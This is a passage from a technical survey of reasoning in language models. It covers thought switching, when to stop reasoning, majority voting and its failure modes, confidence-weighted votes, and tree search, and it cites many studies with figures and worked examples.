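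Peng and colleagues trained models to switch thoughts less often, using a method called Steady Thought. They split traces into thoughts at phrases that signal a switch and at paragraph breaks where the model was unusually uncertain about the next tokens. The model then continued from each thought to an answer while software suppressed words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the answer was right, training made this continuation more likely relative to the text that originally followed the switch.

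Across four models, this cut token use by 19% to 35% and raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.0 points. The training problems were all mathematical, but accuracy on programming problems improved too. Training two of the models only to imitate the successful continuations lowered their accuracy on AIME 2024, so the comparison with the abandoned text seems important.

Such training didn't make models worse at recovering from bad starts when Peng and colleagues had them continue from first thoughts that another model had judged wrong. After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%. Both models still failed to recover from most bad starts.

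### Hard problems produce both switching and errors

Wrong responses could contain more switches even if switching never caused an error. Suppose a model switches twice on every easy problem and solves 90 out of 100, and switches ten times on every hard problem and solves 30 out of 100. Its 120 correct responses would average 4 switches and its 80 wrong ones would average 9.

Real models switch more on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted switches in traces from three open models. Kimi K2.6 switched 1.45 times per 1,000 tokens on the easiest level and 3.41 times on the hardest. It switched more than the other two models at every level and solved the most problems.

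Comparing several traces for the same question removes this confound. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models. Within a question, shorter traces were more often correct for most models, and traces with a smaller share of steps in abandoned branches were more often correct for all ten. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that correct traces were typically shorter within a question, though harder questions needed longer traces. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly for questions that a model solves only some of the time, and unusually short traces also do worse on those questions.

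These comparisons are observational, so an early mistake could cause a trace both to switch more and to fail. Feng and colleagues therefore also edited traces. They took 240 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, cut each one after a failed branch, and had the model continue with the branch left in, summarised or deleted. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

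| Model and branch | Branch left in | Branch summarised | Branch deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

This is good causal evidence that leaving a failed line of reasoning in the text can do harm. It probably overstates the usual harm, because all the edited traces had ended in wrong answers, so their failed branches were more likely than most to have misled the model. In the puzzle experiment by Maniparambil and colleagues, two planted wrong paths, each followed by backtracking, made no measurable difference, but a model's own failed branches may be longer or more persuasive than planted ones. In three of the four cases, replacing the failed branch with a short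 summary kept most of the benefit of deleting it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep a record of rival hypotheses.

Abandoning a branch that could still succeed may waste tokens more than it causes errors. In the puzzle traces that Li and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B, those that abandoned a viable branch were about as likely to end wrong as other traces of the same length on the same task (the odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no difference). The median detour away from such a branch took up 21% of the trace. The error comparison is also observational, and because it holds length fixed, it leaves out any errors that switching causes by making traces longer. It is rough, too, because human annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking.

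Changing course does not seem to be harmful in itself. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that small Qwen and Llama models spontaneously changed strategy in about 6% of traces, and that these traces were usually less accurate than the rest. But when the researchers prompted models to reconsider after uncertain first attempts, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points.

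Of the interventions that favour commitment, the switching penalty comes closest to changing only how much a model switches, and its effects are small. SmartSwitch also uses a second model's judgement, and Steady Thought trains on continuations that reached known answers, so their gains can't be credited to reduced switching alone.

### Committing to a method or to an answer

Much of the evidence on underthinking is about switching between methods rather than between rival answers. In the response with 25 thoughts, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview moved between algebra, geometry and optimisation while looking for a single number. The word "alternatively" can introduce a new method or a new answer.

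Models change their answers less often than readers might expect from the wording of their traces. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), when models were forced to answer at different points in the trace, the answer stayed the same throughout for about half of the multiple-choice questions and changed only a few times for most of the others. A model can therefore switch methods repeatedly in a trace without changing its answer.

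A model could commit to one method, such as checking every finding against all three diagnoses, and keep all three open until it had finished. So a reason to finish one method before trying another isn't a reason to drop the kidney stone diagnosis.

*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) formally models when switching approaches helps a reasoner that has several, each with a different chance of success. In this model, switching after a failed attempt helps because the failure is evidence that the approach is weak, and variety has no value of its own. A reasoner that abandons an approach halfway gets much less evidence about whether the approach is weak.

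### Stopping now or continuing

When a model already has an answer, committing early means stopping there. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The "commitment" is the chance that the model is correct if it is forced to answer at that point. The "verdict" is the chance that its eventual answer is correct if it continues. When the commitment is higher than the verdict, stopping improves accuracy by the difference.

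Suppose two traces about the patient each have a verdict of 50%. The table shows the expected results of 100 attempts from the same point in each trace.

| | Right if stopped now | Right answers lost by continuing | Wrong answers corrected by continuing | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 75 | 30 | 5 | 50 |
| Trace B | 25 | 5 | 30 | 50 |

Stopping gains 25 points in trace A and loses 25 in trace B. A tool that predicted only whether the final answer would be right would give 50% for both, which wouldn't show which trace to stop. If tokens are expensive, stopping can also make sense even when continuing would improve accuracy slightly.

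To measure how often models abandon correct answers, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, when made to stop reasoning and answer, solved a MATH-500 problem correctly. They then ran four continuations from each point. Accuracy could not improve, since every starting answer was already right, and it fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the right answer in all four continuations at 348 of the points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

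Li and colleagues found that, depending on the puzzle, between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution before the model moved on. But most traces that kept searching after finding a correct solution still ended correctly. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models often found the solution to simple puzzles early and then explored wrong ones, but on moderately complex puzzles they mostly explored wrong solutions first.

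Difficulty can also make long reasoning look more harmful than it is. Easy problems tend to finish early, so the traces still running after thousands of tokens are mostly on hard ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell by 8.3 points. Zhou and colleagues split this drop into a gain of 8.5 points within the traces that kept running and a loss of 16.8 points because the traces that finished were more often correct.

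A model's current answer can also be a poor guide to when it should stop. When the researchers inserted a false correction into traces that had a correct answer, only 32% of answers were right if the model was forced to answer immediately, but 94% were still right at the end if it continued reasoning.

A rule that knew the correct answers and stopped each trace at the best checkpoint would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 points for a 7B model. It would also have used 39% fewer tokens. None of the practical rules that Zhou and colleagues tested raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. At least for small models on mathematics, the main benefit of stopping early is therefore using fewer tokens, which is also the appeal of stopping rules based on a model's activations.

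## Sampling many traces and taking a vote

Supporters of voting let each trace commit early. A trace that settles on appendicitis in its second sentence does no harm if other traces settle on the kidney stone, because the set still contains both answers. The rise in QwQ-32B-Preview's pass@16 under the switching penalty fits this view.

The right answer has to win the vote, not just appear in some traces. Whether it wins depends on how often the model gives it and how the model's wrong answers are distributed.

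### Counting votes

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. It samples m traces for a question, ignores the reasoning in them, and returns

â = arg maxₐ Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the final answer of trace i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for each answer, and the formula picks the answer with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half.

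Voting over 40 traces per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 56.5% came from a single trace, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. Wang, Wei and colleagues hypothesised that voting works because correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the answer more than faulty ones do.

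### Two models that are right equally often

Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. Model A gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, while Model B gives one wrong answer the other 60% of the time. The table shows the chance that a vote is right.

| Number of traces | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 (ties broken at random) | 0.51 | 0.32 |
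| 200 | above 0.94 | below 0.02 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

With 200 traces, a vote reliably returns each model's most probable answer, which is right for Model A and wrong for Model B. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that the chance of a vote returning any other answer is at most (A − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2), where K is the number of traces, A is the number of possible answers, and γ is the most probable answer's lead over the runner-up. The lead is 0.2 for both models, so with 200 traces the bound is 0.055 for Model A and 0.018 for Model B. Because the bound depends on the square of the lead, a vote with half the lead needs four times as many traces for the same guarantee.

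*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the model's most probable answer, so it is right only if that answer is correct. Pass@k doesn't distinguish the two models, since both have a 92% chance of producing the right answer at least once in five attempts. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported the same contrast in practice, with majority voting levelling off after relatively few samples while pass@k kept improving.

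The kidney stone case is similar to Model B's. Three in ten traces give the correct diagnosis, but five in ten give appendicitis, so a vote over enough traces will almost always return appendicitis.

### The collision index

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures how concentrated a model's errors are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n traces are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

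C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With many samples, this index approaches the sum of the squares of each wrong answer's share of the errors. Each of Model A's three wrong answers makes up a third of its errors, so its index is 3 · (1/3)², or one third. Model B always gives the same wrong answer when it errs, so its index is 1.

The index leaves out how often the model is right, which matters just as much. A model that is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake also has an index of 1, but a large vote still picks the correct answer. In general, a large vote is right if p > (1 − p) · w, where p is the chance that one trace is correct and w is the share of errors that go to the most common wrong answer. At p = 0.4, the vote is right if the most common wrong answer makes up less than two thirds of the errors.

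### The same model with reasoning on and off

To test whether reasoning models behave more like Model A or Model B, Althoubi used Qwen3, which has a setting that turns the reasoning trace on or off without changing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in training data, size and much else.

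The study collected 74,944 answers, eight per question from each of eight models. Half came from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The study ran each with reasoning on and off, and counted the two modes as separate models. Three of the five question sets contain competition mathematics. The other two are multiple choice. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and MMLU-Pro has questions from many subjects with ten options. Each pair of figures below gives the result with reasoning on first, then with it off.

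| Questions | Qwen3 size | Collision index | Distinct answers | Share of questions mostly answered wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 / 0.379 | 339 / 522 | 3.4% / 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 / 0.297 | 334 / 542 | 3.0% / 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 / 0.141 | 143 / 292 | 17.0% / 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 / 0.096 | 152 / 324 | 13.9% / 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 / 0.218 | 67 / 106 | 6.0% / 30.5% |
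| AMC | 32B | 0.594 / 0.163 | 52 / 122 | 4.8% / 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.771 / 0.650 | 4 / 4 | 33.9% / 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.744 / 0.609 | 4 / 4 | 27.3% / 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 / 0.601 | 10 / 10 | 15.0% / 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 / 0.590 | 10 / 10 | 11.4% / 18.6% |

The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. If the setting had no effect, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because both model sizes belong to one family and answered the same questions. Several of the individual differences could also be due to chance, so the case depends on all ten being in the same direction.

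Reasoning itself probably concentrates the errors, although the index covers different questions in each mode. It can be computed only for questions with at least two wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B made that many errors on only 25 MATH-500 questions with reasoning on, against 117 with reasoning off. Those 25 questions may have more tempting wrong answers, which could raise the index even if reasoning had no effect. To check this, Althoubi kept only the questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. One comparison then had too few questions left to use, but the index still rose in the other nine, with a median rise of 0.124. Diversity collapse during training is one possible cause of this concentration.

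The counts of distinct answers are weaker evidence. On the mathematics questions, reasoning cut the number of different answers in each set to 43–65% of the number without it. But a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to give different wrong answers, and the counts aren't adjusted for this. The multiple-choice results avoid this problem because every option was chosen both with and without reasoning, and reasoning still concentrated the errors on fewer options.

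### Why concentrated errors cost so little

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, yet Althoubi found no clear loss overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which the distribution of errors could matter. When at least half of the usable answers are correct, the right answer nearly always wins, however the errors are distributed. When fewer than half are correct, it can win only if the wrong answers are spread out. The last column of the table gives the share of questions in this second group, which averaged 36.9% with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on over the ten comparisons. Even these figures overstate how often the distribution of errors matters, because they include questions that no vote could get right, since none of the eight answers was correct.

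For 1,000 questions, those averages put 369 in the group without reasoning and 136 with it. Suppose voting corrects a tenth of the 369 but none of the 136, because the reasoning model's errors are concentrated. The model without reasoning still gets 332 wrong, compared with 136 for the model with reasoning. Reasoning leaves far fewer difficult questions, though concentrated errors make each one harder for voting to correct.

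When only one to three of eight answers were correct, voting found the right answer less often if the two Qwen3 models used reasoning, as expected. The vote was right 6.7% of the time for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 13.0% without. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Across all eight models the difference was not statistically significant, partly because the reasoning models had few questions with one to three correct answers.

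On MATH-500, going from one trace to a vote of eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. The reasoning models had far fewer errors left to remove, though, and both groups gained a quarter of the accuracy still available to them. On the other four sets together, voting helped the reasoning models more, if anything, since they gained 16.3% of the available accuracy and the others gained 9.1%.

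### Giving confident traces more weight

If the right answer is in the minority, it might still win the vote if traces that seem more reliable get more weight. Wang, Wei and colleagues tried weighting each trace by its length-adjusted probability under the model. PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K with this weighting and 74.4% with a plain count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong outputs.

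Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five question sets, for 280 combinations. The weights used signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the trace and the amount of hedging. No combination significantly beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five did at the 5% level, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

Weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If an answer leads by six votes to two, each of the two dissenting traces needs more than three times the weight of a majority trace to overturn it, and confidence signals rarely differ by that much. These signals can also mislead. In a combination of six signals fitted to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer counted as evidence for that answer when reasoning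 was off, but as evidence against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that after a trace has committed to an answer, this probability reflects how firmly it committed.

Althoubi didn't test discarding traces, which can change more outcomes than reweighting them but requires many traces to begin with. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) proposes voting among only the most confident traces, in one version the top 10%. According to *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the original experiments sampled 512 traces per question, which left about 51 after the 10% filter. With 128 traces, similar methods barely changed the majority vote unless they kept only the top 10%, and that filter performed worse than in the original experiments.

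### When voting makes answers worse

On hard questions, voting often lowers the chance of a right answer, as with Model B. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models not specially trained to reason. A vote among 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

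Even so, average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average could rise because most losses were small and a few gains were large. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right on each of two questions where a wrong answer is the most common, and a 50% chance on a third where the right answer is the most common. A vote over many samples gets the first two wrong and the third right. Voting lowers accuracy on two of the three questions but raises the average from 30% to 33%.

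Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it isn't surprising that its votes often failed. Bahuguna was unable to test reasoning models. Althoubi's results on the same questions suggest that reasoning models also have this problem, but to a lesser degree, since Qwen3-8B with reasoning on was mostly wrong on a third of the questions.

A system could avoid the damage if it could identify which questions to put to a vote. Bahuguna tried a rule that drew eight samples, accepted their leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise voted with all 64. For Qwen, this scored 36.8%, practically the same as always voting, with about a third fewer samples. A rule that used the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would have reached 48.6%. That figure is probably a few points too high because the same samples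 were used to choose the number and to score it.

The dissenting samples also appeared no less confident than the others. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the leading answer to its question, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next option. The uncertainty was visible only across samples, as advocates of voting assume, but the probability of the final letter did not show which sample to trust.

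### More samples or different models

Voting adds little accuracy for models that already answer almost everything correctly. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) sampled up to 20 traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 models and had another model call pick the most consistent answer. With 20 traces, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several documents. With 15 traces, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 but used about 15 times as many tokens.

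Loo concludes that routine voting is now wasteful, which is fair for questions this easy. But voting removed four fifths of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors, so the result isn't evidence that voting stops working as models improve. Althoubi's four reasoning models had more room to improve on AIME, and they gained 9.2 points there from a vote over eight traces.

More votes from the same model eventually stop helping, because the outcome settles on the model's most probable answer. Adding traces from a different model can change which answer wins. Suppose two models of Model B's type each give the right answer 40% of the time, but one answers 17 whenever it is wrong and the other answers 23. With either model alone, the wrong answer would win with 60% of the votes. If each model supplies half the traces, the right answer wins with 40%, because the two wrong answers get 30% each.

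*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) reports a weighted mixture of two models that beat both of them on AIME 2025. With an unlimited number of votes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would score 73.0%, while the mixture reached 93.3%. The gain over GPT-OSS-20B is one question out of 30, and the researchers had chosen the weights using the same questions. In a fairer test, they chose weights for 165 combinations of three models on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 64% of cases.

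### Overriding the majority

Some systems gather more evidence after the vote and replace the winner if the evidence is strong enough. Ma and Zhang (2026) studied this in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, using 150 recent competition problems and three open reasoning models. A vote of 16 traces was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 traces in only 43% of cases, so no method of choosing among the existing answers could have helped in the other 57%.

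This is a problem for the claim that alternatives survive across samples. In more than half of the failed votes, none of the sampled traces gave the correct answer. More traces might have produced it, but it would still have been rare, and selecting it would have required a method other than voting.

Ma and Zhang then asked for eight more answers and replaced the original winner if enough of them agreed on a different answer. These came from the same model's reasoning, from running programs the model wrote, or from another model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last two rows are averages over three pairs of models.

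| Source of the further answers | 5 of 8 must agree | 6 of 8 must agree | All 8 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

Sampling more reasoning from the same model rarely changed the result. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new traces repeated the mistake in 31% of cases, and no answer got five votes in 60%. Having the model write programs and then running them worked better, perhaps because writing a program leads the model to approach the problem differently. Requiring six programs to agree instead of five eliminated the cases where a wrong answer replaced a right one, and lost few corrections.

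Overrides from a more accurate model greatly improve a weaker model's score, but they are not very useful to anyone who can let the better model vote alone. The weakest of the three models scored 69.6% alone and 83.6% with overrides from the strongest, but the strongest scored 84.0% using only the eight answers it had supplied.

Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, tried to recover correct answers that had lost the vote, using only the model's own samples and internal activations. Most direct corrections failed, but they recovered some of these answers with a method that keeps the vote as the default and adds a limited amount of further evidence for each answer.

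### What agreement between traces shows

Agreement mostly measures how strongly a model prefers one answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far this preference explains agreement on wrong answers. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some runs, simulated independent draws with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in other runs. For five open models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers. So when 30 of 32 traces give the same wrong answer, the model's preference for that answer can explain the agreement without any copying between traces or other hidden fault.

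For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the preference explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who wrote their own prompts, so differences between runs may explain the rest.

Those data come from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), which collected 265,000 samples from 53 participants in a graduate course. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every condition, but only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but were no more accurate. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

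Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content as before on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. The test used just 48 questions, and some of their answer keys may be wrong.

These were not reasoning models, for which agreement may be more informative. Althoubi found that with reasoning on, a correct answer from Qwen3-8B had more agreement than an incorrect one about 92% of the time on MATH-500 and 80% on the other sets. Agreement is useful for ranking answers by reliability, but an answer that 80% of traces agree on doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being right.

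Agreement between different companies' models is not independent confirmation either. In a small comparison by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both got wrong. Chance would have produced about five matches. Shared mistakes limit what a mixture of models can gain, since mixing works only if the models make different mistakes.

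Repeated forced answers from one trace are weaker evidence than answers from separate traces. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that forced answers from one trace share most of their reasoning, so an early mistake affects all of them. A vote across separate traces can correct a mistake that only some of them make, but not one that the model makes most of the time.

Agreement is a more dependable guide to when to stop sampling. In Ding's data, stopping once the answers had converged used 60% fewer samples without increasing errors. On MATH-500, Komiyama and colleagues matched the accuracy of a fixed 100 samples with an adaptive method that averaged about 10. Stopping early loses little accuracy because, if the leading answer is wrong, further samples would only confirm it.

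A system can also report the vote counts, which plain self-consistency discards. A doctor who saw five votes for appendicitis, three for a stone and two for the third cause would have a reason to order the urine test.

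## Tree search and parallel branches

In tree search, a system compares solutions before they are finished, so it can stop using tokens on a weak one and continue a better one, whereas a vote has to wait until every trace has finished. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had already described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions in the 1950s.

### How tree search works

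Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, applied tree search to GPT-4. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a search could go like this:

1. **Propose.** The program asks the model for possible first moves. Suppose it suggests 4 + 9 = 13, 10 − 4 = 6 and 13 − 9 = 4. Each move leaves three numbers.
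2. **Score.** The model rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The first move leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. The second leaves 6, 9 and 13, and the third leaves 4, 4 and 10. Both of these can.
3. **Keep.** The program keeps the branches with the best scores, here the second and third.
4. **Expand.** The model proposes further moves from each surviving branch. From 6, 9 and 13, the move 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.
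5. **Back up.** A program that follows one branch at a time returns from a dead end to the last position with untried moves. A program that keeps several branches side by side, as in this example, rarely needs to.

The branches here are different routes to a valid equation rather than rival answers, as they would be in a search over diagnoses.

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 of the harder puzzles. It solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 9% with a vote over 100 chains. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one branch at each step and 74% when it kept five. At least one of 100 separate chains was right for 49% of the puzzles. Those 100 chains used 6,700 generated tokens per puzzle and cost $0.47, while the tree search used 5,500 and cost $0.74.

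About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first equation. Each chain consisted of three equations with no chance to revise, and GPT-4 was not a reasoning model. A current reasoning model can drop a bad first move within its trace, so the jump from 4% to 74% is little evidence of how much tree search would help one. Even in 2023, tree search helped GPT-4 only slightly where it already did well, raising accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

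### What a bad evaluator costs

Tree search saves tokens by discarding branches, but it may discard those that lead to a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a puzzle one time in ten, and a program can check its answers. At least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Now suppose a tree search uses as many tokens as those ten attempts, and the model always proposes at least one good move. The search succeeds if the evaluator keeps at least one good branch at every step. If it does so with probability q at each of d steps, and its mistakes are independent, the search succeeds with probability q^d.

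| Chance of keeping a good branch at each step | Success after 3 steps | Success after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A three-step search beats ten separate attempts only if q exceeds 0.87, and a ten-step search only if q exceeds 0.96. A larger budget makes this harder. Doubling it to twenty separate attempts raises their probability of success to 0.88, but doubling the search budget gains nothing if the evaluator is no better at choosing from a longer list.

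Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this pattern in two models with 7 billion parameters. They trained separate models to score partial solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was right. On the MATH competition problems, search guided by estimates of eventual success beat repeated sampling when each produced one solution. Sampling overtook it at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. The search also used more computation, because it generated eight candidate steps for each branch it kept.

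To find out why searches failed, the researchers continued each partial solution several times and checked whether any continuation reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, the search had held at least one branch that could still succeed, but the evaluator discarded all such branches. For one of the models, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 3 points on the easiest problems to 24 on the hardest, which search is meant for.

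Pruning can improve results overall even when it discards some correct entries. When Yao and colleagues ran tree search on 20 small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct entry impossible because it didn't recognize the word, as with "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search reached the full solution of three crosswords that it had missed with pruning. But it also spent many steps on hopeless branches, and only 41.5% of the words in its output were correct, compared with 60% with pruning.

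A good evaluator can't help if the model never proposes a good branch. In *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested proposing and evaluating separately by replacing first the evaluator and then the proposer with a program of known accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B proposed much better moves than the 8B version but was hardly better at judging them. Yao and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry on the Game of 24, where GPT-4's proposals with GPT-3.5 as evaluator solved 64% of the puzzles and the reverse pairing solved 31%.

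The benefit of tree search also depends on the task. On logic puzzles about who is lying, which have far fewer possible moves than the Game of 24, Chen and colleagues found that tree search often did worse than an ordinary chain of thought, and did better only with a very accurate evaluator. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) likewise found that tree search worked well with a perfect evaluator, but that most open models of the time were mediocre evaluators.

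### Tree search in training

DeepSeek tried to train R1 using Monte Carlo tree search but gave up. This method, best known from game-playing programs, uses the result of each trial to update the scores of the steps that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the attempt as unsuccessful, but says such a search can help an already trained model answer questions.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decisions behind R1, summarises DeepSeek's two reasons for abandoning tree search. Text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess has moves, so DeepSeek capped the number of extensions from each point, which could leave the model stuck with the best of a poor set of branches. The search also needed a second model to score each step, and that model was hard to train. Without reliable scores, the main model couldn't keep improving by learning from its own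 searches.

Later methods have made tree search work in training by changing the size of the steps and the source of the scores. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into RLVR but adds 256 tokens at a time, so a solution of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 steps deep. In tests of steps from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

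*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (Yu, Jang and Yu, 2026) describes DATPO, a method that doesn't use a step evaluator. The model writes several complete traces, then writes new continuations from selected points in each. A program checks every final answer, and the value of a fork is the share of its continuations that end correctly. If one fork has a value of 0.25 and a later fork on the same branch has a value of 0.75, the text between them gets a credit of 0.5. DeepSeek's method, by contrast, gives every token of an output the same credit.

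For the same number of tokens, these trees were more likely than separate samples to contain a right answer, because the branches share their opening text and the model writes it only once. With a fixed budget, trees that forked at random points solved 10.0% of the test problems, while trees that forked at the start of the most uncertain sentences solved 17.3%. Forking at the most uncertain single tokens solved only 12.0%, since those tokens tend to cluster in one short passage.

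DATPO also gives harder problems more branches and rewards useful segments that differ in meaning from their siblings. After training, Qwen2.5-3B solved an average of 54.9% of problems at least once in 8 or 64 attempts, depending on the problem set, compared with 48.2% after ordinary RLVR. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 60.4% and 58.3%. Single-attempt accuracy rose by one to two points. An earlier tree method, TreeRL, did slightly worse than ordinary RLVR on repeated attempts with both models, so a tree structure alone doesn't explain the gain.

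### One long search or many separate samples

A model can also search within its own trace by trying a branch, noting that it failed and going back. It could instead use those tokens for several short, separate attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at equal computation.

With the same amount of computation, a model can generate more tokens in several short traces than in one long trace, which puts long traces at a disadvantage. Each new token in a transformer attends to all the earlier ones, so attention computation grows with T(T + 1)/2 for a text of T tokens. One trace of 4,096 tokens needs about eight times as much attention computation as eight traces of 512, although the rest of the computation is the same.

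The researchers trained small models from scratch on CountDown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 with four numbers and a varying target, and on hard Sudoku, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. One model learned from records of a depth-first search, including its dead ends, and searched within a single trace. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, which counted as successful if any attempt was right. Separate attempts did better on CountDown at every budget. The single long search did better on Sudoku, though its lead shrank as the budget grew.

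Qin and colleagues give three reasons for the split:

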